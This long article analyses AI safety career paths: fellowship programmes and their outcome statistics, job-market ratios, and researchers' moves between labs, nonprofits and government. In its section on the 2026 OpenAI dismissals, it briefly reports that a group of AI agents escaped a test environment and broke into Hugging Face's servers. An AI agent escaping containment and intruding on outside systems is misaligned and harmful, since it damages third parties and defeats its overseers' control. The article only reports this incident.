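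But Kidd's next step was to help run MATS. He visited the organisers in Berkeley and gave them recommendations based on his experience of running things, and they invited him to help with the next round. The founders later moved on. He was running the programme by 2022, before he finished his doctorate. He had passed through every stage in order, but he became a manager of researchers. He told Haimes that his research had been "not as people facing as I wanted". The notes to BlueDot Stories' *Why AI Safety Needs Founders* also describe depression, long COVID and a PhD he almost didn't finish.

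*How I made my career choices* describes a technical researcher's own career, which took the stages out of order, at least under the rules used for the eleven. The list of career steps begins with a doctorate in AI safety, so safety work came before MATS. The researcher also attended a bootcamp run by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. After MATS, the researcher briefly led an independent research group, then held research jobs at two organisations outside the frontier labs.

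This writer already wanted to be a technical safety researcher, and the two programmes were mainly a way to find out what kind of job would suit the writer. They spent about a year and a half trying different things, and learned from the programmes that they burned out easily and needed to work at their own pace. In the funnel, a programme is preparation for a first job, which leaves out how programmes help people already in the field decide where to work.

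Policy entrants often already have a profession. A lawyer describes one such path in *My reflections on doing a research fellowship*. The Pivotal Fellowship offered them a place in December, and they moved from Oxford to London for nine weeks of research that began in February. They already knew they wanted to study the legal liability of AI labs, particularly in Britain. Three or four possible mentors were unavailable, and the lawyer found one only around the time the fellowship started.

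The lawyer finished a paper but regretted not applying for more opportunities during the fellowship. They had assumed that a finished piece of work would make them a more suitable candidate. Turner had held a similar belief about years of study. Both came to think they had been wrong to wait, which suggests that the staged order can slow people down when they treat it as a requirement. The lawyer's account covers how they got onto a programme but doesn't mention a later job, so it's unclear whether they became a policy researcher.

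Calvin Duff had much more experience before his first AI policy programme. According to his IAPS biography, he built neural networks for brain–computer interfaces at a NASA research centre, then spent a decade in the British Foreign Office. He worked in Zimbabwe and later in Hong Kong, where he led reporting on national security trials. He also trained for two years in Cantonese and written Chinese. On a winter fellowship at GovAI, he studied how Chinese online media discuss Western essays about transformative AI. He became a senior fellow at IAPS in 2026. His career fits the sideways account because he brought a rare combination of skills from other fields, but he still went through two programmes.

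Ashyana-Jasmine Kachra came to safety work at a frontier lab with a politics degree. According to the notes to BlueDot Stories' *Quitting OpenAI When Everyone Else Wanted In*, a research project with 90 women around the world drew her attention to digital harms and changed the direction of her career. She received 700 job rejections. At OpenAI she worked on red-teaming GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 3, which meant attacking them to find their weaknesses. She is now an ethics and safety manager at Google DeepMind. The notes mention no safety programme, though her current title suggests that research may not be her main work.

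Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, is the clearest recent case of someone entering AI safety from another field. In July 2026, shortly after winning the Fields Medal, he announced that he would leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* gives his age as 38 and describes an academic career that ran through Princeton and Harvard. The career it describes includes no safety course or fellowship, but he had already co-written a paper in 2025 on "omnicidal" futures, in which AI kills most or all of humanity. He told the *Toronto Star* that he considered AI safety the most important question of our time.

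Tsimerman may also have had reasons to leave mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) describes his love of being the first to solve hard problems and his worry that his field is now in jeopardy. According to the notes to his interview on the podcast TOE, he is leaving academia temporarily and grieving as he does so. He is the kind of theorist Geoffrey Irving hopes to attract, though he may go back to mathematics. Few people could follow his route, because a Fields Medal is enough to convince an employer of someone's ability, whereas most applicants need a reference.

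These six people were chosen for variety, so adding them to the eleven would not produce a better percentage. Their careers show that all three results are possible, including the reversal, which does not appear in the table. The two people who took safety jobs without a recorded programme both joined frontier labs, and both policy researchers entered through fellowships.

All of these people got at least as far as a programme. *An AI safety career switch postmortem* describes someone who prepared for years and did not get in. The writer studied philosophy at Oxford, worked as a software developer for about five years and became alarmed about AI when OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019. They taught themselves calculus and statistics in their spare time and made friends at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. In 2023, burnt out from coding, they decided to help machine-learning researchers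 and policymakers understand each other. They took a master's in international affairs in Canada, wrote a thesis on how states should prepare for an AI crisis and completed a summer internship in government.

They then applied for every government job that sounded related to technology policy, and to every organisation affiliated with the International AI Safety Report that had vacancies. The people they met kept telling them how well qualified they sounded, but they didn't get a single interview. They gave up a year after the internship ended.

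On paper, the writer resembles Duff, with experience of both software and government. The biggest difference is probably depth, since Duff had ten years in the Foreign Office and the writer had one summer placement. The writer thinks a lack of hard policy experience hurt their chances, and that they overestimated how many jobs there would be. They mention no fellowship in AI safety or policy, so they may also have lacked a reference from someone employers in the field knew. One failed job search isn't enough to tell which of these mattered most.

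## Programmes taken in or out of order, and the gaps between them

For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay went through the LinkedIn profiles of more than 600 past and current fellows of selective AI safety programmes and found that only about a fifth listed a second programme, before or after. Under the staged account, one would expect more people to have moved from an easier programme to a harder one. Records of what fellows did next are patchier. Ryan Kidd of MATS says that 80% of its fellows found permanent jobs in the field, but he includes people living on grants, and some fellows went months without work.

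### Programmes before and after

Clay picked nine "late-stage" programmes, which he believed could lead directly to a job. Of the 647 people in his total, 80 (12.4%) had done another programme earlier and 72 (11.1%) did one later. Altogether 139 people (21.5%) did at least one other. That is fewer than 80 plus 72 because some people belong to both groups:

80 + 72 − 139 = 13

About 13 people, or 2%, therefore had a programme on each side of the one Clay started from.

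| Programme | Profiles | Another programme before | Another programme after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 33 (15.1%) | 15 (6.9%) |
| GovAI | 118 | 15 (12.7%) | 12 (10.2%) |
| ERA | 84 | 8 (9.5%) | 17 (20.2%) |
| Pivotal | 67 | 8 (11.9%) | 10 (14.9%) |
| Talos | 62 | 11 (17.7%) | 12 (19.4%) |
| Apart | 52 | 6 (11.5%) | 9 (17.3%) |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 5 (16.1%) | 3 (9.7%) |
| Tarbell (journalism) | 21 | 1 (4.8%) | 0 |
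| IAPS | 12 | 4 (33.3%) | 0 |

The rows add up to 665 profiles, so Clay seems to have counted some people under two programmes.

MATS fellows were about twice as likely to have done another programme before MATS as after it. At ERA it was the other way round. Clay found this surprising because he thinks ERA is as prestigious and competitive as most of the others, and he suggests that it acts as a feeder for other programmes. But ERA had only 25 cases, and if each were equally likely to fall before or after, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in nine. For MATS, it would occur less than one time in 50.

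*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a 2026 review of rejection letters, sorts programmes by how ready an applicant should be. It puts MATS, PIBBSS and IAPS in the most advanced stage, and GovAI, ERA, Pivotal and Talos one stage lower. In Clay's table, the three advanced programmes have 42 fellows with an earlier programme and 18 with a later one, while the four below them have 42 and 51. The minority who do more than one programme therefore seem to move to more advanced ones, as the staged account predicts. However, the review describes its placements as "somewhat vibes based", and one reader objected to seeing SPAR and AI Safety Camp in the same stage as ERA.

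Clay also counted links between pairs of programmes. MATS had 13 links with SPAR, nine with AI Safety Camp and seven with ARENA. GovAI had 13 with ERA, nine with IAPS and seven with Talos, which Clay found especially surprising because the policy programmes are smaller. The policy counts may be inflated, because a person on both the GovAI and IAPS lists could have been counted twice. Only four of the 12 IAPS fellows listed any other programme, so that list can't account for all nine links between GovAI and IAPS, and some probably came from the GovAI list. The MATS links couldn't have been double-counted this way, because Clay did not collect alumni lists for SPAR, AI Safety Camp or ARENA.

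### What the profiles miss

Clay included current fellows, who have had no chance to do a later programme. If 150 of the 647 people were still on their programme, the 72 with a later one would make up 14.5% of the 497 who had finished, compared with 11.1% of everyone. Including recent graduates also lowers the share, since someone who finished in June may start a second programme in January.

Earlier programmes are probably undercounted too. Clay could see only what people had posted, and he expects fellows to leave less competitive programmes off their profiles. William Saunders's staff biography, for example, omits two early placements. The 218 MATS profiles also cover only about half of the 446 fellows whom Kidd counted in January 2026.

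Clay infers from the 12.4% that fellowships mostly take people from outside the "standard fellowship stream". If the profiles are roughly right, few fellows did an easier programme before a harder one. But a fellow with no earlier fellowship could still have finished a BlueDot course, spent two years in a student group and read about AI risk since school. People who joined in the first years also had few programmes to do beforehand.

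Some people did programmes in the reverse order. One respondent to MATS's 2024 alumni survey was taking part in AI Safety Camp and had just finished an introductory fellowship on s-risks (risks of suffering on an enormous scale). Another had done MATS in 2023 and then improved their machine-learning skills at ARENA. They would have preferred to do MATS in 2024, with those skills, and worried that having already attended would count against them if they reapplied.

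Clay considers it inefficient that more than 10% of fellows go on to another fellowship. A commenter disagreed, describing a fellowship as funding and mentorship for a change of career, which some people need for three months and others for six. On this view, a second programme extends the first, and the order matters less than the total time.

### MATS alumni in 2024

Of the 72 people who answered the 2024 survey, 49% (about 35) were working or interning on alignment or control, and 29% (about 21) were doing alignment research independently. One person reported working on capabilities.

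Together, 56 of the 72 respondents were in the field, or 78%. But with a response rate of 46%, the survey missed about 85 of some 157 alumni. If none of those 85 were in the field, the share for all alumni would be:

56 ÷ 157 = 36%

If all of them were, it would be:

(56 + 85) ÷ 157 = 90%

The true share is almost certainly between these limits. For example, if non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to be in the field, it would be about 57%. The limits are lower for people working or interning somewhere, from 22% to 76%.

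In the MATS survey, 54% of respondents (about 39 people) had applied for a job since the programme and got past the first round of interviews. Among those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. That is at most about 25 people, ten fewer than the number working or interning. The others may have returned to doctorates or jobs they already had, or found work without a normal application.

Some survey respondents described situations that percentages don't capture. One had returned to a PhD at Imperial College and was trying to turn an idea from MATS into a thesis project. Another was a postdoctoral researcher on unrelated topics who thought about alignment in their spare time. A third had been applying "for years" for any safety position that fitted their constraints, and had begun to doubt that they would make much difference.

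### Permanent jobs and grants

On The Cognitive Revolution in January 2026, Kidd said that of the 446 people who had been through MATS, 80% had gone on to "permanent jobs in AI safety" and about 98% were employed in some capacity. That would be about 357 people in permanent safety jobs.

Other statements from MATS suggest that the 80% covers a smaller group. When MATS announced its summer 2026 programme on an academic mailing list, it gave the same figure only for alumni who had graduated before 2025. A post advertising the same cohort gave MATS's figure as "about 80%" directly after the total of 446, without that limit. Leaving out recent graduates would tend to raise the percentage, because someone who graduated in late 2025 had had only a few months to find a job.

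"Permanent" is also a generous word, because some of the 80% are not employees. Kidd explained that they are independent researchers with grants from Coefficient Giving or the Long-Term Future Fund. He considers this "a fine situation", and for some people it is, but when a grant runs out the researcher must win another or find something else. The survey respondent who had been applying for years described short grants as "too stressful for me now that I've tried it". Another found independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and said the people they met through MATS made it bearable.

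Kidd didn't say how many of the 80% were on grants. In the 2024 survey, 21 of the 56 people in the field were independent. If that proportion still held, about 50% of fellows would be working or interning at an organisation and 30% would be working independently. The independent share may well have fallen since, because safety teams have grown quickly.

Many fellows first live on a grant during the MATS extension, which follows the main programme. To join the spring 2024 extension, they needed their mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and funding they had obtained themselves, usually from one of the same two funders. A CV might list the ten-week main programme and the four-month extension as about six months of continuous research at MATS, even though the person had to secure new funding partway through.

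### Five months after the extension

The extension in spring 2024 had 36 fellows and ended on 25 July. MATS followed up about five months later and heard from 18 of them. It reports the results mostly as percentages, but they convert neatly into people:

- six were doing independent research (33%)
- four were doing a PhD (22%)
- three had no employment (17%)
- three worked at established organisations (17%)
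- one had co-founded a safety organisation
- one was building skills in industry, outside AI safety

These add up to 18. In its summary, MATS gives the share at technical safety organisations as 6%, or one person. That would make the total 16, so the larger figure in the body of the write-up is probably right.

Three of the 18 respondents were unemployed, but this is too small a sample for a reliable rate. Another 18 people didn't respond, so between 8% and 58% of the cohort could have been out of work. MATS still treated the three cases as a partial failure to prepare participants for life after the programme. It defined employment broadly, as any paid position in a company, university or programme that also provides professional contact, so the three did not have even a temporary placement.

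This is consistent with Kidd's 98%, which means that about nine of 446 fellows were without work at one moment. That is plausible if most people who struggle at first find something within a year or two. But the 98% doesn't measure how long the search took.

Near the end of the extension, 16 fellows described their plans. Almost all hoped to join an existing safety organisation, and about 43% made this their first choice. MATS later found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a frontier lab and then joined one, but two people did enter or continue a PhD as they had hoped. One person who joined a safety organisation thought they probably would not have done so without MATS.

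Independent research was a gap for some, who were still looking for a permanent position. Most of those who had considered it before the extension ended worried that independent work would be unstable, and fellows mentioned repeating MATS as one option.

MATS says fellows commonly get stuck because they have no backup plan, struggle to move from supervised research into industry, or lack technical skill or research experience. Visas also limited the options of people from outside the United States. MATS proposed identifying at-risk fellows early and helping them make a backup plan.

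Gaps are even more common straight after a short course. When ARENA's fourth round ended in October 2024, four of its 33 participants had full-time safety roles, and another 24 were applying or planned to. At the end of the sixth round, four of 27 told ARENA they had confirmed offers to start or continue full-time technical safety work within four months. Both figures describe participants' job status on the last day of a five-week course, when few would have had time to apply anywhere.

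### Applying again

Many people apply more than once before their first programme. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of about 2,200 applicants (roughly 26%) for summer 2026 had applied to MATS before.

Returning applicants did much better than first-time applicants. In the final stage, mentors rank the applicants they would accept. They ranked 86 of the 567 returning applicants in the analysis (15.2%) and 102 of the 1,633 first-time applicants (6.2%). Of the 188 applicants ranked, 46% had applied before. Being ranked didn't guarantee an offer, because there were only about 120 places. A fellow whose profile shows one programme and no earlier steps may have spent a year or more trying to get in.

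In MATS's empirical track, which covers research by experiment, returning applicants were about 1.6 times as likely as first-timers to reach the last stage (49% against 31%). Once there, they were about 1.8 times as likely to be ranked (25.9% against 14.6%). These figures do not support MATS's conclusion that most of the returning applicants' advantage comes from getting through the early stages. The two groups in the last stage had nearly the same average score from the earlier stages, so mentors apparently saw something that the scores did not measure, possibly better research ideas or just a clearer sense of what the mentor wanted. The ratios are approximate because the analysis includes 791 people in the last stage of this track, while MATS says elsewhere that about 600 advanced.

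The comparison doesn't show that reapplying helps everyone, because people who came close the first time have more reason to try again, and those whose prospects haven't improved may not bother. MATS asked only whether people had applied before, so it can't distinguish a second attempt from a fifth, or a near miss from an early rejection.

*2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025) records 22 hours spent on one MATS application: four on the general form, 13 on applications to particular mentors, two on a coding test and three on a work test. The application did not lead to an offer. Because other programmes ask similar questions, yeedrag recommends polishing the MATS answers and reusing them.

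Repeated applications are probably more common now than when the field's older members entered. According to a comment on *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every stage). Someone who could have got in on the first try in 2022 could have needed several attempts with the same record in 2025.

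Rejection can also send people back to an earlier stage. The review of rejection letters covers 20 organisations, nearly all of which encourage people to reapply. Almost half the letters recommend BlueDot, which is frustrating for applicants who have already taken its courses. The review's author describes the feeling of being "stuck at the starting gate". ML4Good, which runs introductory bootcamps, takes a more helpful approach, with seven versions of its letter, including one that invites overqualified applicants to teach. The author believes that discouragement drives some people out of the field, but has no count of them.

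### Breaks and returns

There is very little evidence about people who left safety research and came back. Most of the cases in MATS's surveys are people returning to a doctorate, which may itself be safety research, so they may never have left the field. One alumnus said that going to MATS had slightly strained their relationship with their PhD supervisor, because they had gone away to do something unrelated to their thesis. Another respondent felt out of place at MATS and became less involved, and a third planned to finish a project and then decide whether to stay in technical research. MATS didn't report what the last two did next.

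To find people who left the field and later returned, researchers would have to check on the same people more than once. If 80 of 100 alumni are in the field, and over the next year ten of them leave and ten others return, a second survey would again find 80%, even though 20 people had moved. Clay says his dataset could show what share of alumni are still in the field one, two and three years after a fellowship, but he hasn't published those figures.

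He estimates that around 80% of alumni of the nine programmes now work in AI safety. He produced the figure quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and his own judgement to decide which jobs counted, and he calls it "directional". Several commenters were surprised by how high it was. It matches the figure for MATS, though MATS is among the most selective of the nine, so one might expect a lower figure for the others.

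### Results from other programmes

The outcomes that programmes publish are hard to compare. For *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters audited what 17 of them had made public. She is an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety and had no stake in the programmes. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their outcome figures. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group.

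The programmes with the highest figures gave the least detail. LASR Labs, a research programme, says in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni went on to work in AI safety or security, but does not give the number of people. Talos gives 70% (58 of 83 alumni) in an appeal for donations. Thomas-Walters found no full report from either.

BlueDot advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months" of finishing a course, but it doesn't define an impactful role or say how many graduates the figure is based on. It also reports more than 10,000 alumni. If the 25% applied to all of them, more than 2,500 people would have found such roles, which is above the lower end of Kidd's estimate for the whole field. Either BlueDot counts many jobs outside full-time AI safety work, or the figure covers only recent graduates. The 80,000 Hours figure of about 14% is easier to interpret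 because it covers only full-time AI safety work.

AI Safety Camp, which Thomas-Walters believes is the oldest of the 17, has published the most detailed outside assessment. The camp's organisers commissioned it from Arb Research, a consultancy whose directors are camp alumni. Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin of Arb looked up 101 participants from three of the camps. Twenty-one had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but had since published something other than work that grew out of their camp project. After excluding people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, the assessors judged that eight had plausibly changed course towards AI safety.

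They also surveyed participants from all the camps, and 24 replied, about 10% of participants. Seventeen respondents worked on AI safety or had side projects in it, one had left the field, and one was still hoping to enter. Eight had begun moving into AI safety before the camp. This is the only source on programmes that records anyone leaving the field, but one departure among 24 self-selected respondents gives no useful estimate of how often people leave.

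Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who narrowly got into a programme with those who narrowly missed. The two groups should be similar, so a difference in their careers 18 months later would be good evidence of what the programme added. Programmes already have applicants' scores, and much of the outcome data is on LinkedIn. She suspects that some programmes mainly pick people who would have entered the field anyway. In support, she cites MATS's finding that 30% of surveyed alumni would have taken part without a stipend.

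Kidd replied that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into safety careers faster, and that speed has value even if they would have arrived eventually. When a commenter suggested choosing at random among the best applicants, Kidd objected that even slightly worse selection could do harm if very powerful AI is only a few years away. That objection doesn't apply to looking up past applicants who narrowly missed a place. The harder problem is that many of them probably went to another programme or got into MATS a year later. Comparing them with participants would then measure what MATS adds over a similar programme or a delay, which could be little even if programmes in general matter a great deal.

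### Places and jobs

In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Weronika Żurek (2026) expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to graduate from research programmes that year. She reports that many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and Pivotal reports a similar rate for itself. She also found that many programmes take fewer people than they have room for. The largest programmes are growing. MATS has moved to three cohorts a year, which would mean about 360 fellows annually if each matched the summer 2026 cohort of about 120.

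Nobody has counted the jobs available to these graduates. The closest substitute is Żurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, which covers AI safety and security listings on the 80,000 Hours job board over the three years to March 2026. The board tagged 1,571 of them, about 520 a year, as needing research skills. At that rate, there would be roughly four or five new fellows for every research posting.

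The ratio is a crude measure of a fellow's chances. Some employers hire without advertising or fill several posts from one listing, and there were probably more vacancies in 2026 than the three-year average suggests, all of which would improve those chances. But fellows compete with experienced researchers for the same postings, and employers ask for a second skill in many of the listings, including software engineering in 362 of the 1,571.

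Policy looks similar. Żurek guesses that the number of people finishing governance programmes each year is in the mid-hundreds. Over the three years, the board carried 414 listings that combined research with policy, or about 138 a year. Policy fellows can also take jobs that involve no research, and including those brings the total to about 300 listings a year.

The field's growth gives another rough check. Kidd's figures of 2,000 to 4,000 full-time people and 25% annual growth imply that the field adds 500 to 1,000 people a year, besides replacing those who leave. If 80% of the 2026 fellows took newly created full-time jobs in the field, they would fill 1,600 to 2,000 posts, and the field would grow by at least 40% in one year even if no one else joined.

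The 80% figure from MATS's earlier cohorts probably won't hold across all programmes in 2026, unless hiring speeds up sharply or many fellows already have a position to return to. Żurek also doubts that the share for all late-stage programmes is much above 80% and sees several reasons it could be lower, especially for short or remote ones. Some graduates will start a PhD, live on a grant or join another programme, and an alumni survey might count any of these as staying in the field.

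Competition for programme places is also increasing. Kidd said that applications to MATS were growing by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 a year. If applications grew by 50% a year and the field by 25%, then after three years there would be about 73% more applicants per person working in the field. Kidd attributed the mismatch to employers' high standards and perhaps to a lack of people starting new organisations.

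## Moves between companies, nonprofits, universities and government

Many AI safety researchers have changed employers since their first job in the field. Some moved from one frontier lab to another, some left labs for nonprofits or government, and others founded organisations. Nobody knows how common such moves are, because the large datasets on AI careers group people by skill, employer or degree and don't separate safety staff from other researchers. The evidence on safety staff is mainly individual careers, plus a former employee's estimate of departures from OpenAI.

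### Counts of movement

Zeki Data, a British data company, used public information from August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten AI companies. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that 25% of those who had left DeepMind in the previous year went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Zeki excluded managers, so a researcher who left to run a team could drop out of the data.

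*#2 AI Labs*, an industry analysis from 2025, measured how many new employees were still at each company two years later. The table combines its figures, which cover all kinds of staff, with Zeki's.

| Company | Still there after two years | Arrivals per departure | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
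| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) | Not reported |

Anthropic and DeepMind kept almost the same share of new staff for two years, yet their ratios of arrivals to departures differ by a factor of about ten. The ratios come from different periods, but growth probably explains much of the gap. Suppose two companies each have 100 researchers and lose ten in a year. If one hires 20 people and the other 200, their ratios are 2 and 20, although researchers were equally likely to leave either company. Allowing for growth gives a rough departure rate:

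departures in a year ÷ staff at the start = growth rate ÷ (arrivals per departure − 1)

For OpenAI this is 97% ÷ 4.7, or about 21%, and for Anthropic it is 152% ÷ 21, or about 7%. Both results are approximate because the growth rates are averages over several years, while the ratios cover only 2025.

If safety researchers left the three labs as often as their colleagues, between a fifth and a third would be gone within two years. They might stay longer because they care about the work, or leave sooner if they lose confidence in how the company handles risk.

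Academic studies of mobility are larger but poorly suited to studying AI safety careers. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) uses employment records from 2010 to 2023 to follow about 1.2 million AI workers in the United States. It identifies them by searching job titles and descriptions for AI skills, so an alignment researcher and an engineer who builds film recommendation systems could both count. It links two firms if one has hired at least one such worker from the other within five years, so a link doesn't show how many people moved.

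*The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) reconstructs careers between 2000 and 2020 from the affiliations on AI papers, starting with about 1.17 million authors. It uses a list of terms for universities and government agencies to separate industry from everything else, so it could count a nonprofit such as Redwood Research as industry. The method also misses informal publications such as LessWrong posts, which were the most common type of alignment publication in the 2024 MATS alumni survey, at 45%. *Career Transitions and Trajectories* (2018) follows computer science PhD graduates as they move between industry, academia and government, so it leaves out safety researchers without doctorates.

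AI Watch, a public database that Issa Rice began building in 2017, is closer to a career register for AI safety. It lists people and their positions. For companies that build AI, Rice tries to add only people who work on safety. But he says the database is missing many former staff and many start and end dates, which are both needed to count moves. The site may also remove people who ask, for instance because they are starting a career in mental health, if their information isn't easy to find elsewhere. So people who leave the field could disappear from the record.

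The group that left OpenAI around the end of 2020 to found Anthropic included Dario Amodei, who had led OpenAI's safety team before becoming its vice-president of research, and Chris Olah, who had led a separate interpretability team. Several people from the policy team also left for Anthropic. None of the seven people on OpenAI's main alignment team at the time of the split had joined Anthropic by 2022, and four still worked at OpenAI, so even a complete list of that team's members would understate the role of safety staff in the split.

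### Between frontier labs

Jan Leike has done safety research at three frontier labs. According to MDWiki's *Jan Leike*, he earned a PhD at the Australian National University and spent six months at the Future of Humanity Institute before joining DeepMind. He moved to OpenAI in 2021 and two years later began co-leading its "superalignment" project, which studied how to align systems far more capable than people. He resigned in May 2024. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) quotes his complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

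Leike joined Anthropic the same month to do what Fortune (2024) called "basically the same job". In January 2026 Ryan Kidd described him on The Cognitive Revolution as co-lead of Anthropic's alignment science team. His moves since DeepMind would not show up in a survey that covered only whether he still worked in AI safety.

Nicholas Carlini studies adversarial machine learning, including how attackers can make models fail. He joined Google Brain in 2018 after his PhD, and Google later merged Brain into DeepMind. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) announced that he was leaving after seven years to continue his research at Anthropic "for a year". Willison, a software developer and blogger, wrote in a note on the announcement that friction over publishing was part of the reason. Carlini was still at Anthropic in June 2026, when Willison linked to a report that he was about to meet US officials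 about restrictions on the company's models.

Other researchers may have left DeepMind for similar reasons. Nolan reports that the company introduced tougher internal reviews and a six-month embargo on some papers, and that staff left over the same period. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing. One former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

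John Schulman co-founded OpenAI and left for Anthropic in August 2024, writing that he wanted to deepen his "focus on AI alignment". Fortune (2025) reported that by February 2025 he had joined a startup run by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief. The startup had not yet announced a clear product direction, so outsiders could not tell whether he was still working on safety.

Noncompete clauses can also leave gaps that look like career breaks on the CVs of researchers who move between labs. DeepMind reportedly enforces clauses that keep some researchers from joining rivals for six to 12 months (Fortune, 2025).

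### Nonprofits, government and universities

Paul Christiano led OpenAI's alignment team, left in early 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. In 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Beth Barnes also left OpenAI and built a team at Christiano's nonprofit to test models for dangerous abilities. That team later became a separate organisation, METR. William Saunders left OpenAI in early 2024, according to Fortune (2024), and now appears on METR's staff page. Geoffrey Irving worked on safety at OpenAI and then DeepMind before joining the UK AI Security Institute.

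All four had worked at OpenAI, and Barnes and Saunders both went to METR. This fits the community account's prediction that people move between organisations whose staff already know each other. But similar moves would be likely in any specialised field with few large employers, so they are weak evidence for that account.

People also move from government to the labs. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, was a special adviser to Boris Johnson when Johnson was British prime minister, as Willison notes. The US AI Safety Institute recruited an anthropologist named Russell, who had spent more than a decade at government research agencies and then worked at the University of Maryland, according to the US Department of Commerce's announcement of the institute's leadership.

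Researchers who study the inner workings of models can probably move from a lab to a nonprofit or university and continue their work more easily than those who study how a weaker AI can supervise a stronger one. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that people can do excellent research on inner workings with openly available models, which are about as capable as the frontier models of a short time ago. He thought access to the newest models mattered more for the research on supervision.

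Moves between universities and labs are often hard to date, because people may keep a post at both. Zico Kolter, for example, was a professor at Carnegie Mellon when OpenAI appointed him to its board in August 2024. Leike and Carlini moved from university to lab early in their careers, and neither has gone back. Jacob Tsimerman, who left mathematics for OpenAI, may still return to a university.

### From a programme to founding an organisation

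Marius Hobbhahn founded Apollo Research after MATS. One respondent to the 2024 MATS survey wrote that Apollo "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". Another, who reported founding the research organisation Timaeus, thought that something like its research agenda would probably have existed anyway, but that MATS had brought it forward by more than a year. A founder of PRISM Eval thought MATS had saved more than six months, and that "possibly" no version of the organisation would have existed without the programme.

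MATS says that 10% of alumni who graduated before 2025 have co-founded active AI safety startups. The figure counts alumni, not companies, so three who start one company together count as three. It leaves out startups that have closed.

The staged account ends with people taking a junior post and later mentoring newcomers, but a founder may skip the junior post and create jobs for others. Founding an organisation can also take someone out of research. One alumnus in the survey combined research with team-building and mentorship at their own organisation, and whether research is still their main work probably varies from month to month. A list of researchers that excludes executives could easily omit Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo.

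### Resignations in protest and dismissals

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until he quit in April 2024. That August he told Goldman that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) remained. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. He described the departures as "just people sort of individually giving up", not a coordinated walkout. He believed that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI but not ready for it, and that the company had become less willing to let staff publish research on the risks.

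The estimate comes from one critic of the company, who could not speak for everyone's reasons for leaving. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems". The figure also counts some people who left the company but stayed in the field. Leike and Schulman, for example, both went to Anthropic to work on alignment.

Some people's jobs changed while they stayed at the same company. After OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team, some of its members did similar work on other teams. Fortune (2024) reported that Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, and that the company disbanded the AGI Readiness team he had led and moved its staff to other teams. The CVs of the people who stayed might show several unbroken years at OpenAI.

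Public records often don't show why someone left. OpenAI's exit agreements before mid-2024 could bar former staff from criticising the company, so a person's silence is not evidence that they left on good terms. Accounts of a dismissal can also conflict. In 2024, OpenAI reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, for leaking information. In his own account, he stresses that he had written a memo criticising the company's security and had refused to sign a staff letter demanding that the board resign.

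A similar dispute followed in 2026. On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it later identified as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) says the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

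The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. In July OpenAI had revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it fired him for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

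OpenAI replied on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. The two accounts are partly compatible, because someone can share information as part of a safety job and still break a rule about how to share it. Neither side's public account gives details of what the three shared or what permission they had, so these accounts are not enough to judge between them.

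The Associated Press story doesn't cover the three researchers' earlier or later jobs, so it is unclear whether they left the field after their dismissals or only changed employers, as Leike did after resigning. A CV probably wouldn't show much about why someone left either, since dismissals and resignations both appear as an end date.

### Alumni in capabilities work

In the 2024 MATS alumni survey, one of the 72 respondents (1.4%) chose "Working/interning on AI capabilities" to describe their current work. MATS lists three alumni who chose this category, including two who answered too late to be counted in the statistics. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which works on the first stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of text. Another did "alignment and pretraining" at Anthropic. The third described their work as "AI safety-boosting startups" at a business incubator.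 Alumni classified their own work, and someone else with either of the last two jobs might well have chosen the alignment category.

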